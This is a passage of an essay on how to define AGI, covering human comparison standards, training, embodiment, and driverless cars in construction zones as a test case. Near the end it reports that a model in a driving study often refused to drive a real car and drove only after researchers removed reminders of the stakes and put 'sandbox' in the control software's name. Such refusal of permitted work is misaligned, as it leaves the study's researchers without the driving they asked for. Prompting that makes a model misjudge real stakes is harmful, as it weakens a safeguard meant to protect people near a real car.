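All four verdicts of "not consistent" depend on reading "general" as "covering everything", which it seldom means in ordinary use. Chollet's phrase about limited generality is no more contradictory than calling a hospital "general" when it treats many kinds of illness but sends some patients elsewhere.

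Goldfeder and colleagues also overlook how Legg and Hutter's measure works. They argue that an agent that spread its energy over infinitely many tasks would have none left for any of them. But the measure gives simple environments most of the weight, so an agent can score well without spreading its energy evenly. Their point that nobody can calculate the score exactly is stronger.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. Such a system would be "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and could also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. Researchers would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This has much in common with Chollet's definition, as they acknowledge.

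The proposal is right to include tasks beyond human ability, which a definition based on people leaves out, but it still compares systems with people. A system that could never learn to drive better than people would fail, so this standard is stricter about driving than the usual human standard, which requires only ordinary driving. "Any task humans can do" is also at least as hard to test as OpenAI's "most economically valuable work". Goldfeder and colleagues leave "useful" undefined, although which of the infinitely many non-human tasks count depends on what that word means. Speed alone, unlike Chollet's measure, doesn't account for what a system already knew.

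They expect such intelligence to come from specialists, and say that one AI should fold proteins and another should fold laundry. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, supports their view, since its designers trained it for that one task. They add that some large models already send each query to a specialised part of the network. Using specialists is good advice for engineers who want the best possible result on one task. It does not count against generality, because a single system that chooses the right specialist for whatever a user asks has a wide range.

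### Generality relative to a choice of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone says which tasks count. He writes the claim as AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*), where *A* is the system, *T* the set of tasks, *μ* the weight of each task, *Π* the scoring method, and *B* the budget of computing, memory, data and time. The system must then meet nine conditions, including breadth, transfer of learning from one task to another, and accurate estimates of its own chance of success.

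His first theorem is that the verdict can change with the weights given to different tasks. The proof takes one task the system does well and one it does badly, and puts all the weight on each in turn. For example, a theorem-prover that cannot drive would pass if only proving theorems counted and fail if only driving counted. The proof is correct, but nobody proposes to test generality on a single task, and the proof does not show how much the verdict would vary among sensible weightings.

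Another of Majumdar's theorems is that a small change in the task weights can disqualify a system. Suppose the definition allows a system to fail on 5% of tasks, by weight, and the system fails on none that carry any weight. If a tester finds a task it cannot do and gives that task 6% of the weight, the system no longer qualifies. Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, but his proof requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate, here 5%. A system whose failure rate is well below the limit is therefore less fragile than he suggests.

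His most useful result is that if a system's score has to hold up under every possible weighting of the tasks, the only score anyone can guarantee is the one on its worst task. A verdict that doesn't depend on the weights therefore requires an every-ability standard. The weights hardly matter for a system that is about equally good at everything, but they matter a great deal for the uneven systems that people argue about.

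### What is left of the human yardstick

The objection seriously weakens the claim that the human range is the natural measure of generality. People may be the only accepted example of general intelligence, but some learnable tasks are outside the human range, and a mind could do many of them while being unable to do some that people find easy. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that AI will develop this way, with superhuman and subhuman abilities side by side, and rejects the idea of a single line from narrow AI through the human level to superintelligence.

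A practical standard doesn't depend on that claim. Architects size doorways to fit people without assuming that the human body is a natural unit of length. We also design roads and kitchens, and write contracts and job descriptions, for people with roughly human abilities. An employer who wants a machine to take over from a person therefore has good reason to ask whether it can do what the person did. In Majumdar's terms, the employer has chosen a set of tasks and can say why. The employer needs a "sociological comparison", the phrase Majumdar uses to dismiss "human-level".

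Gubrud's 1997 test, whether a machine could take a person's place at work, was practical in this sense. People who defend the ordinary-person standard on these grounds can still require driving, because so much work involves it. But they can no longer argue that a system lacks general intelligence just because it cannot drive.

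## Which person, which tasks and how much training

Definitions of AGI usually compare a system with a "human" without specifying which person, which tasks or how much training that person has had. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls relying on an unspecified "human" the decisive weakness of definitions that require a system to match or outperform people, because anyone claiming success can choose a favourable comparison group without saying so. A system may write better than the average adult but worse than the average journalist. People also differ in education, culture and access to tools, so Majumdar considers "human" too vague a reference point.

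### The best person, the average person or almost everyone

Some definitions of AGI require a machine that can do anything a human can do. Taken literally, this means matching the best person at every task, which no person can do. Einstein, for example, could not have beaten a chess grandmaster. Chen likewise says, in Johnson's account, that no individual can know everything and solve every problem. People who use such a definition may still call it the human level and conclude that AGI is far away because no system has reached it.

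In *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, Yitz lists 18 possible definitions. The easiest requires only that a system beat random guessing on an unfamiliar multiple-choice test. Others require it to write a bestseller, win a court case against a human lawyer or drive a truck across the United States. Yitz argues that most people would fail almost all of these tests, and that a standard people can't meet is too narrow. Most people would clearly fail the bestseller test, but it is less clear that they would fail the truck test, since many adults could drive one after some lessons.

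The usual alternative is the median person. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of these tasks, since current models already are.

Even a "typical" person can be ambiguous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a definition common in expert surveys, under which a system must do most human jobs no worse than "a typical human". Most people would do a surgeon's job badly, so the definition is very easy to meet if it refers to people in general and much harder if it refers to a typical member of each profession. The same review describes a stricter definition that requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Two forecasters could disagree by years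 about when AGI will arrive only because they are comparing it with different people.

One critic of the demanding definitions thinks general intelligence should include at least the average person, and arguably most people. The critic proposes three terms. "Baby AGI" can solve unfamiliar problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average. "Weak AGI" reasons as well as people do but may lack other abilities, such as long-term memory. "Strong AGI" can do everything an average person can do on a computer. Baby AGI is close to Yudkowsky's below-human general intelligence, and strong AGI is close to the stock human standard without physical tasks. The critic also thinks having several milestones is useful in practice, because rapid progress is easy to overlook when the only milestone is distant.

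Someone else replied that a definition of AGI is bad if it includes most humans. They argued that people with unusual abilities do the interesting things humanity does. They also argued that the public has spent years reading that AGI might kill everyone, so people will misunderstand developers who now use the word for something with the abilities of an average office worker. The critic answered that those warnings were mostly about superintelligence, which already has its own name.

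The reply is right that words carry associations, but it does not support comparing AI with any particular person. It is mainly about what AI could do to the world, and a milestone can describe that directly. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, tries to avoid the term "AGI" because it "practically begs to be watered down". She proposes watching for a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that could go on maintaining and copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to run power stations, mine quartz and manufacture chips, so her milestone requires a lot of physical work. Cotra is comparing AI with an industrial civilisation, since no individual could do all this.

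### How many people would pass?

Hendrycks's group and Burnell and colleagues each divide the mind into ten abilities. A standard could require at least the median score on every one. If the abilities were independent, a person would have a one-in-two chance of passing each and a (1/2)¹⁰ chance of passing all ten, so only 1 person in 1,024 would qualify.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, one person in 11 passes.

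The second figure follows from treating each score as the sum of two equally variable parts, one shared by all ten abilities and one specific to that ability, which gives a correlation of 0.5. If each part is measured from its average, a person is above the median on an ability when the specific part is larger than the negative of the shared part. The ten specific parts and the negative of the shared part are eleven numbers drawn from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the lowest. The person passes everything if the negative of the shared part is the lowest, which has a 1 in 11 chance.

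The table compares this standard with some alternatives.

| Standard | People who pass if abilities are independent | People who pass if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least the median on all ten | 0.1% | 9% |
| At least the median on six or more | 38% | 45% |
| Above the 10th percentile on all ten | 35% | 60% |
| Above the 1st percentile on all ten | 90% | 93% |
| Average score at least as high as the median person's | 50% | 50% |

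A standard that requires at least median performance on every ability therefore excludes more than 90% of people, even if abilities are fairly strongly correlated. Someone could still hold machines to that standard, just as regulators can require a car to pass every safety test, but they could not defend it as requiring only what an ordinary person can do.

An average-score standard avoids this problem, but it would let a system with no long-term memory qualify if its other scores were high enough. Another solution is to still require every ability but lower the bar to what almost everyone can do. If the bar is the 1st percentile, at least 90% of people pass, and the correlation between abilities makes little difference. This bar also better fits the usual complaint about uneven AI systems, which is that a system that proves theorems fails at something nearly any adult can do, not that it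 is slightly below the median at something else.

Most people could fail a very long test even if almost everyone can do each task on it. Suppose there are 100 tasks and 99% of people can do each one. If success on one task were independent of success on the others, only about 37% of people could do all 100. Legg proposes that testers spend months searching for an ordinary task that a system cannot do. If they searched that long for a task that a particular person could not do, they would probably find one for most people too. They would need to allow a few failures, or count only failures on tasks that practically everyone can do.

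Real mental tests show the same pattern. *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery* looked at children and adolescents who took five tests of abilities such as attention and memory. By definition, about 9% score at or below the 9th percentile on any one test, but 29.1% did so on at least one of the five. If the scores were independent, 38% would have. *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults* examined 730 adults without neurological or psychiatric conditions. Among those with 12 years of education, 49.2% scored at or below the 16th percentile on at least one test, as did 36% of those with at least 16 years. Such figures help clinicians avoid diagnosing an impairment from a single low score, which healthy people often have.

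Fourati argues for penalising uneven scores partly because extreme weakness in a single mental ability is associated with impairment in people. The evidence on healthy people fits this, since most of their low scores are not extreme. That evidence supports requiring a minimum score for every ability, but one much lower than the median.

Burnell and colleagues set too high a standard when they treat a score below the median on even one faculty as a significant cognitive weakness. On the assumptions in the table, at least 10 people in 11 have such a weakness. They also describe a system that is above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least 50% of people. This is true of each faculty separately, but if the system is only just above the median on all of them, about 91% of people are still better than it at something, or almost everyone if the abilities are independent. To match 90%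 of people on everything, it would need to be at about the 99th percentile on each faculty.

Benchmarks can also raise the standard by treating a group of people as one person, as ARC-AGI-3 and ARC-AGI-2 do. Each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two people within two attempts, but the average person scores 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. A system that scored 70% would beat the average person but still fail tasks that some people can do.

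### Does a body count?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed judging machines by typed conversation, partly because this drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". He did not want to penalise a machine "for its inability to shine in beauty competitions", or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

Nobody thinks beauty is a form of intelligence, but making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is harder to classify. It takes hands, and it also involves recognising the coffee machine, guessing which cupboard holds the cups and noticing when the water runs out.

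Chen and colleagues defend leaving out physical skills with the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech for much of his life. His physical limitations did not make him less intelligent, so they conclude that motor skills are separate from general intelligence. They add that people would call an alien intelligent even if it could communicate only by radio.

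In the comments at Daily Nous, Story accuses them of inconsistency here. Their definition of AGI was based on human cognitive tasks, and he counts motor control among people's core cognitive abilities, so the alien might be intelligent without meeting that definition. Conner, also in the comments, objects that Hawking did have a body and pursued his own goals. Some people think general intelligence needs a body because it needs feedback from its surroundings.

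Story is right about the definition, but the Hawking example still shows that someone can lose nearly all control of their limbs and remain generally intelligent. It doesn't show that every part of a physical task is irrelevant to general intelligence. Hawking could not have made coffee in a stranger's kitchen, but he could have told an assistant how to do it. Testers could set a machine the same task by letting it see through a person's camera and give directions through an earpiece. If the machine directed the person well, it would lack only hands. But if it repeatedly sent them to the wrong cupboard, or failed to tell them to fill the coffee maker with water, it would lack a mental ability that Hawking had.

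This test leaves out physical skills that people cannot put into words, such as balancing or catching a ball. Whether those skills are cognitive depends on the classification. Burnell and colleagues include motor movements under "generation", one of their ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills, and Goldfeder and colleagues object to definitions that leave out locomotion. Brains do a lot of work to keep people upright, so saying that AGI must do "cognitive tasks" doesn't settle whether it needs physical skills.

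Disability raises a further problem for standards that require particular senses. Turing thought that a machine could be educated like a child even if it had no legs or eyes. He pointed to Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child and learned through touch, as evidence that education needs only some means of two-way communication between teacher and pupil. Keller earned a college degree, but she could not have scored more than 80 out of 100 on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use, because visual and auditory processing are worth 10 points each.

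Nobody would conclude that Keller lacked general intelligence. A machine that gets clear pictures from a camera but can't count the people in them has a different weakness, because it receives the information and can't use it. A fair test of generality would therefore present a problem through whatever channel the system can use, and count a failure only if the system still couldn't solve it. An employer who needs photographs inspected would still test vision, but for a practical reason unrelated to whether the system is general.

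A body might still matter indirectly. Morris and colleagues don't require AGI to have one, but they accept that a system may need to act in the physical world to learn enough about it for some cognitive tasks. If so, systems without bodies should do badly on those tasks. A test that included those tasks would detect the weakness without a separate rule that AGI must have a body.

### How much training each side gets

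Most people in the world do not know the rules of chess, so a machine could match the median person without being able to play at all. One suggested solution is to compare AI with the median person after a month's training, on every task that people do at a computer. By then, most people could play a reasonable beginner's game of chess. The test could also allow the AI system whatever training a person would need, since the system could not otherwise know an organisation's confidential procedures.

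A new call-centre employee might be competent after a month of training, but few people could translate a Japanese contract after a month of studying Japanese. The month-long standard would therefore require a system to do call-centre work well but to know hardly any Japanese, and in general it would require the least in the skills that take people longest to learn.

In Ng's test, by contrast, a judge trains the system for a job over a few days and then compares its work with that of a skilled professional. The two standards might give much the same result for call-centre work, but Ng's is far stricter for work on Japanese contracts, because a system could pass only if it already knew Japanese or could learn it extraordinarily fast. His test measures learning and existing knowledge together, though a judge could separate them by choosing a job that depends on rules invented for the test.

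The table shows how much these standards differ in whom they compare with a system and what preparation they allow.

| Standard | Human comparison | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education | Same instructions, examples and access to tools for people and the system |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | Median adult who already has the skill | No fixed amount |
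| A month's training | Median person trained for the task | A month for the person, and comparable training for the system if it needs it |
| Ng | Skilled professional | Possibly several days of training during the test |

No one could train for a month in each of the roughly 1,500 jobs on the list that Nilsson used, because that would take 125 years. The human comparison is therefore a different ordinary adult for each job, and a system that had to do all the jobs at once would again have to match a group. One person would be a fair comparison if the system only had to be able to learn whichever job a judge picked.

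Developers could also avoid the 125 years by training 1,500 copies of an AI system for a month, each in a different job. Genewein and colleagues note that people can copy an AI system exactly, including what it has learned, and that similar copies can share what they learn. If developers could combine what the copies learned, they would have one system with all the skills. Otherwise they would have 1,500 specialists, and the evidence for generality would be that any copy could have learned any of the jobs.

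For machines, "training" can mean anything from reading a manual to months of further computation. Turing wanted to build a simple "child machine" and teach it, and as a first approximation he assumed that this would take about as much work as educating a human child. On this view, a long education doesn't count against a machine, just as years of school don't count against an adult. It matters more if we are asking how soon the machine can take on a job nobody has prepared it for.

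Tools make the comparison even harder. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the tools from the model. They admit that this is rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Their protocol reduces the problem by giving people and AI systems the same access to external tools.

Genewein and colleagues point out that human ability grows with technology, so in the extreme case people could do anything a superintelligence can do by building one and asking it for help. They avoid this problem by comparing AGI with individuals living today, and superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years using the technology of 2010. The stock human standard needs a similar restriction, because if the ordinary adult can use the latest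 AI system, every improvement in that system also raises the level it has to reach.

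## Driving through a construction zone as a test case

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that slow progress on self-driving cars made AGI look further away. An AI with human-level general intelligence should certainly be able to drive, he wrote, but a car can drive itself without general intelligence. He therefore called driving a "lower bound" on human-level intelligence. Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to spread onto the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks reasoned that AGI would take at least that long, because it would have to drive and do much more.

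A slow forecast for driverless cars implies that AGI is far off only if an AGI has to be able to drive, which the stock human standard requires and Agüera y Arcas's view doesn't. Even under the stock human standard, the forecast is weak evidence. A reader quoted interviews in which Urmson expected small driverless services within five years and the full change in 30 to 50, including the time companies need to build the cars. Brooks replied that the longer figure was for cars that could go anywhere at any time. But under that standard, anyone who expects AGI in ten years should also expect machines to drive by then. Forecasting that driving will take 30 years already assumes that AGI won't come sooner, so the forecast isn't independent evidence that AGI is far off.

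### Driverless services since 2019

When Brooks wrote, every experimental self-driving car on public roads had a human minder aboard. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, let only 400 approved people use its trial in Phoenix. Brooks counted a vehicle as an autonomous taxi only if it had no safety driver, members of the public chose the destination and paid, and it shared ordinary streets with human drivers.

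Waymo now meets all three. Its service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride. The cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The cars still can't go anywhere at any time, but Brooks had told his readers to expect the first services to cover limited areas.

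Progress in driving has nonetheless been slow by the standards of recent AI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares fields by "time horizon", the time a person needs for tasks that a system completes half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that horizons in software and reasoning were doubling every 2 to 6 months, while the horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system was doubling about every 20 months.

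METR estimated the Tesla figure from drivers' reports of how far the car went before they had to take over. If a car needs help once every *k* minutes on average, and the risk is constant, its chance of driving *t* minutes without help is e^(−*t*/*k*). That chance falls to half when *t* is *k* × ln 2, so a car that needs help every 100 minutes on average has a time horizon of about 69 minutes.

A 50% success rate is useless for a taxi, and making the system reliable enough means doubling the time between failures many times. Going from one failure an hour to one every 10,000 hours requires just over 13 doublings. That would take about 22 years at Tesla's pace, or four and a half at one doubling every four months. METR warns that people may use Tesla's system mainly where they know it works. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the data METR would need.

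Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers and reports fewer injury crashes per mile for its own cars. The AGI Society lists these comparisons among the benchmarks for autonomous driving. But most miles are routine, and Brooks warned one reader that "average case performance does not include edge case performance". A car with a low overall crash rate could still make bad mistakes in rare situations.

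### What the driver has to do

Suppose a crew has dug up one lane of a two-lane street. Cones lead across the double yellow line into the oncoming lane, and a worker holds a sign with STOP on one side and SLOW on the other. A driver has to recognize that the cones and temporary signs override the painted lines and any map, and has to interpret any waving the worker may do. Then the driver must infer who goes next, perhaps by waiting for the last oncoming truck, and follow a path that would normally be illegal. The driver has only seconds for each decision, and people are working a few feet away.

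*ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) includes more than 7,000 images of construction zones in 18 US cities. The signs carry 360 different texts, some meant only for pedestrians or delivery vehicles. Equipment varies from city to city, and the rules can change while the driver watches. In one sequence, a worker holds up a STOP sign, then turns it to SLOW as a truck passes, so a system could recognise every object in the first image and still not know when to go.

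The driver also has to decide whom to obey. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* describes an intersection blocked by emergency crews, where a traffic director sends cars against the normal flow. *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, a forum post, adds the case of people who pose as road workers to rob a vehicle. The post's question, whether driving on any road requires AGI, is the converse of Brooks's claim. Brooks himself was unsure. Waymo's ordinary rides suggest that most driving does not require AGI, so if any driving does, it is probably the rare cases.

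People find work zones hard too. Ghosh and colleagues report that more than 700 people die in them each year in the United States, and that 954 died in 2021. Some of those crashes have nothing to do with misreading a sign, but a fair test shouldn't assume that human drivers always cope.

### Four causes of failure

A system may fail in a construction zone because it missed something, responded too slowly, lacked training on such places, or could not reason about an unfamiliar situation. Testers can rule out the first three causes one at a time by describing the scene to the system in words, stopping the car while it plans, and letting it practise. If it still chooses badly after all three, poor reasoning is the likely cause.

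| Cause | Does it count against flexibility? | Does it count against the stock human standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Only if the system gets clear information and can't use it | Yes |
| Speed of response | Only if the system can't allow for its own slowness | Yes |
| Missing training | Only if the system needs far more practice than a person | Yes, if it still can't drive after comparable training |
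| Reasoning about the unfamiliar | Yes | Yes, if ordinary drivers would cope |

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on general-purpose models. It tested four models on driving a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course marked by cones in a parking lot. The models could request camera images and set the steering, speed and duration of each movement. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake. The car kept moving while a model thought, until its last command ran out. Each model had up to three attempts in one conversation and reviewed its mistakes after each failure.

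| Model | Share of course completed on each attempt | Median wait before a driving command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49%, 100% | 4.9 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9%, 10%, 45% | 22.2 seconds |
| Grok 4.6 | 8%, 11%, 10% | 12.5 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6%, 6%, 6% | 5.4 seconds |

Astra took 4 minutes and 44 seconds to reach the finish, moving at about a third of walking pace. Ramabadran and colleagues say that a sixteen-year-old could do it in well under a minute. Each model had only one series of attempts, so luck may explain some of the differences. The car was also awkward to control, because it could not turn very tightly and on one attempt reached 2.8 metres per second when Sol had set a speed of 1. There were no workers, signs or other traffic, so the course tested only a small part of what driving through a construction zone requires.

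#### Perception

Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn, where the models misjudged which side of a diagonal row of cones the lane was on. Ramabadran and colleagues class this as a failure of perception, but the models could see the cones. Sol decided that the cones' colours marked the left and right edges of the lane, as coloured buoys mark a shipping channel, and drove over the line. It misinterpreted what it saw, which does count against flexibility.

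Failing to read a distant sign is different because, as with Helen Keller, missing information is not a lack of intelligence. Ghosh and colleagues tested a program for reading text in pictures, and it got only 13% of the words right on small signs, but about 35% when they cropped the signs and doubled their size. Poor eyesight is still a good reason to refuse someone a driving licence.

#### Speed of response

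Astra typically took 4.9 seconds between one action and its next driving command. A car going 60 miles an hour travels about 130 metres in that time. No ordinary driver is that slow, so Astra would fail the stock human standard on a freeway even if all its decisions were right. The same model on faster hardware might pass without being any more general.

A flexible driver can also make up for slow reactions by going slower. After its first failure, Astra proposed shorter movements at 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second. On the second attempt it kept to those speeds and looked at the cameras 33 times instead of 13, which is evidence of flexibility. Grok also identified its problem and planned to send each command before the previous one ran out, but on the next attempt the car still stopped between all its commands, which is evidence against Grok's flexibility.

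#### Missing training

Ghosh and colleagues tried two general-purpose programs for finding objects in pictures, and both did very badly on work zones. The better one scored 4.2 out of 100 for average precision, a measure that is higher when a program finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. A program they trained on their own pictures scored 30.4. But training in some cities carried over poorly to others, where barricades and other equipment looked different, whereas someone who learned to drive in Pittsburgh has little trouble recognising a barricade in Denver.

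Training on ordinary driving doesn't seem to be enough to prepare a model for construction zones. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could plot paths through scenes from the ROADWork collection. GPT-4o failed in 70% of the scenes and Gemini 2.5 in 80%, while three systems designed for driving failed in 77% to 82%. All these models are now old. The test also scored each path by its distance from one reference path, so a different path could fail even if it was safe.

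Liao and colleagues then built a library of past failures, with rules and short programs to correct them. For each new scene, their system looked up similar cases and applied the stored corrections, which cut the average error to about a third of its previous level. This suggests that a lack of relevant experience caused many of the failures. But part of the improvement came from the researchers' own work, since they wrote templates for the rules from traffic regulations.

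We can't infer much about a system's flexibility from its lack of training alone, because people also have to learn what an orange cone means. But if the system needs thousands of labelled pictures to learn what a person learns from a few, that is evidence against its flexibility.

#### Reasoning about the unfamiliar

Researchers can use hand signals to test perception and reasoning separately. In *SafeGesture*, Kim, Afroogh and Jiao (2026) showed models photographs of six gestures and described a setting, such as a lane with moving traffic or a hospital ward. The models had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses, such as stopping at once or checking with a person. GPT-4o named 98.4% of the gestures correctly but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time.

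Kim and colleagues next told the models in words what the gesture was. No model got more than 56.2% of the responses right, so recognizing the gestures better would hardly have helped. A model that ignored the pictures and always gave the most common answer for each setting would have scored 58.3%. The test has weaknesses, since the researchers and a few colleagues decided which responses were right, and people can disagree about a still photograph. The version of GPT-4o tested dates from August 2024, so the results are more useful for showing how to find the cause of a failure than for judging what current models can do.

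Moving gestures are difficult even for experts. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, 2025) found that models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 at classifying traffic gestures, where 1 is perfect, compared with an expert baseline of 0.70. A model that misreads an ambiguous wave may be no worse than an ordinary driver, but a sensible driver who is unsure waits or asks.

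Refusal is separate from the four causes. During development, Astra often declined to drive a real car, and reassuring it about the safety driver made it refuse sooner. It drove reliably after Ramabadran and colleagues removed most reminders of the physical stakes and put the word "sandbox" in the name of the control software. The refusals matter to anyone who needs a driver, but they are weak evidence about Astra's generality, because someone who refuses to drive may still be able to.

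### When Waymo's cars drove through the cones

In June 2026 Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 cars because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp in April, and that on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that closed a lane. A passenger who had a similar experience that month told ABC7, in *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), that the car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away".

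Waymo gave two causes but did not say how many incidents each explained. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better cameras would not fix the second fault, which is a failure to weigh one danger against another. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similar fault in another Waymo recall, in which cars could detect a flooded lane on a fast road and slow down, but not stop.

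The recall report isn't enough to tell whether Waymo is worse than an ordinary driver at this task, because it doesn't include how many closed freeway lanes Waymo's cars met or how often human drivers go wrong at them. Waymo's cars were driving about 3.9 million driverless miles a week that spring, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, so the thirteen entries work out to roughly one for every 1.6 million miles. That is a small number for a fleet of this size, but most of those miles were nowhere near a closed freeway lane.

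The repair is more informative about flexibility. Engineers improved the software's recognition of construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Every driverless car had the update within two weeks, far faster than anyone could retrain 3,871 people. But the cars had not learned these changes on their own. A system that needs engineers to revise it after it meets a new kind of closure is narrow in Goertzel's sense, however safely it otherwise drives.

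Waymo also made more remote assistance available from people who are not in the car. If those people resolve the hardest situations, the driverless service relies partly on human ability. A fair comparison with ordinary drivers would therefore have to account for how often a car needs help and what the helpers contribute.

### How people learn to do it

An ordinary adult can't drive through a construction zone without training either. California requires learners under 18 to complete 50 hours of supervised practice. A road test usually takes less than an hour and may not include roadworks. About one in ten Americans of driving age has no licence, and most adults in the world don't drive. A fair test would therefore give a machine comparable lessons.

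Many new drivers first encounter a closed lane after passing their driving test. They cope largely because they already know what a person holding a sign wants and what a hole in the road would do to a car. Getting through is evidence of flexibility because they have applied general knowledge to a situation they never practised. The same performance is much weaker evidence of flexibility in a system trained on thousands of work zones. A better test for such a system would be a situation outside its training, such as a farmer using an umbrella to direct cars around escaped cattle.

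Astra improved after one failed attempt, which is far less than 50 hours of practice, but driving a slow lap of an empty parking lot takes much less skill than earning a driving licence. A more informative test would give a general model 50 hours with an instructor and then a road test. The model would have to retain what it learned from one day to the next, which current models do poorly. To separate driving ability from the awkwardness of the controls, testers could also have people drive the Corolla from a laptop, with the same still images and delays.

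### One system or several

Waymo's success does not support the claim that a general model is AGI. If one system drives and another proves theorems, "AI" can do both, but there may be no single system that can. The AGI Society makes this point about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it, so finding the proof was not evidence of what Astra could do.

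A general model could, however, use a driving system. The simplest way would be to order a taxi, but a person who orders a taxi has not shown that they can drive. Other designs connect the model and the driving system much more closely. Ramabadran and colleagues mention DriveVLM, in which a language model with driving-specific training chooses a rough path and a conventional planner refines it. Their own Corolla also used existing software to turn the models' commands into steering movements. People steer by practised routine while they think about where to go, so dividing the work does not in itself mean that the system can't drive.

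The general model makes the car more flexible if it helps when the driving system meets a situation it can't handle. Suppose the car stops in front of a worker who is waving it into the oncoming lane. If the model interprets the wave correctly, checks that the lane is clear and directs the car across the line, the two systems together have done something the driving system couldn't do alone. Taking five seconds to decide would do little harm because the car is stopped. If the model can only start the trip and a person has to get the car past the worker, the model adds almost nothing to the car's flexibility.

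Researchers could test this by giving a general model the same camera views and controls as Waymo's remote human helpers, and comparing its decisions with theirs when cars get stuck. The model would need the judgement that construction zones demand, but not fast reactions.

Such a combination could meet the stock human standard for driving if it drove as well as an ordinary adult, including in work zones, without more human help than ordinary drivers get. Testers would have to specify its parts in advance and use the same package for every other task. Otherwise developers could add another specialist system after each failure, and would end up with something like MIRI's Kludge AI. Allowing combinations also weakens Brooks's argument, because AGI developers could use an existing driving system instead of waiting for a general model to learn to steer.

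How much credit the general model deserves depends on who connected it to the driving system. If engineers spent a year connecting it to one car, much of the credit is theirs. But if the model used the manual for an unfamiliar driving system to connect itself, then learned through cautious trials what the system could and couldn't do, that would be good evidence of general ability, even if the model could never steer a car without it.

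## Whether abilities rise together in people and in AI systems

A model that proves theorems but drives badly may soon drive well, or it may go on driving badly for years while it gets better at mathematics. If abilities rise together, a system with general ability will soon be able to do everything an ordinary adult can, and it will hardly matter which standard people use. If each ability takes separate work, AI could have general ability years before it matches an ordinary adult's full range.

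Suppose AI reaches the human level in each of ten abilities at a random time within a ten-year period. If the ten dates are independent, AI will on average reach that level in six abilities after about 5.5 years and in all ten after about 9.1. It would therefore meet a standard that requires six abilities about 3.6 years before one that requires all ten. If the abilities always arrived together, it would meet both standards at the same time.

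### The g factor in people

Abilities tend to go together in people, as the psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904. Pupils' scores in French and English had a correlation of 0.67, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spearman explained this with a single common factor, *g*, which had a correlation of 0.88 with French. If French and English have nothing in common except *g*, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with *g*, so English would have a correlation of about 0.76 with *g* (0.67 ÷ 0.88).

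A common way to extract such a factor is principal component analysis. Researchers put all the tests on the same scale, then find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation among people. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, this first component accounts for a share of

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*.

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the general factor, measured as the first principal component, accounts for 55% of the variance in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual figure for people at 40% to 60%, and notes that sets of tests assembled independently give almost the same factor.

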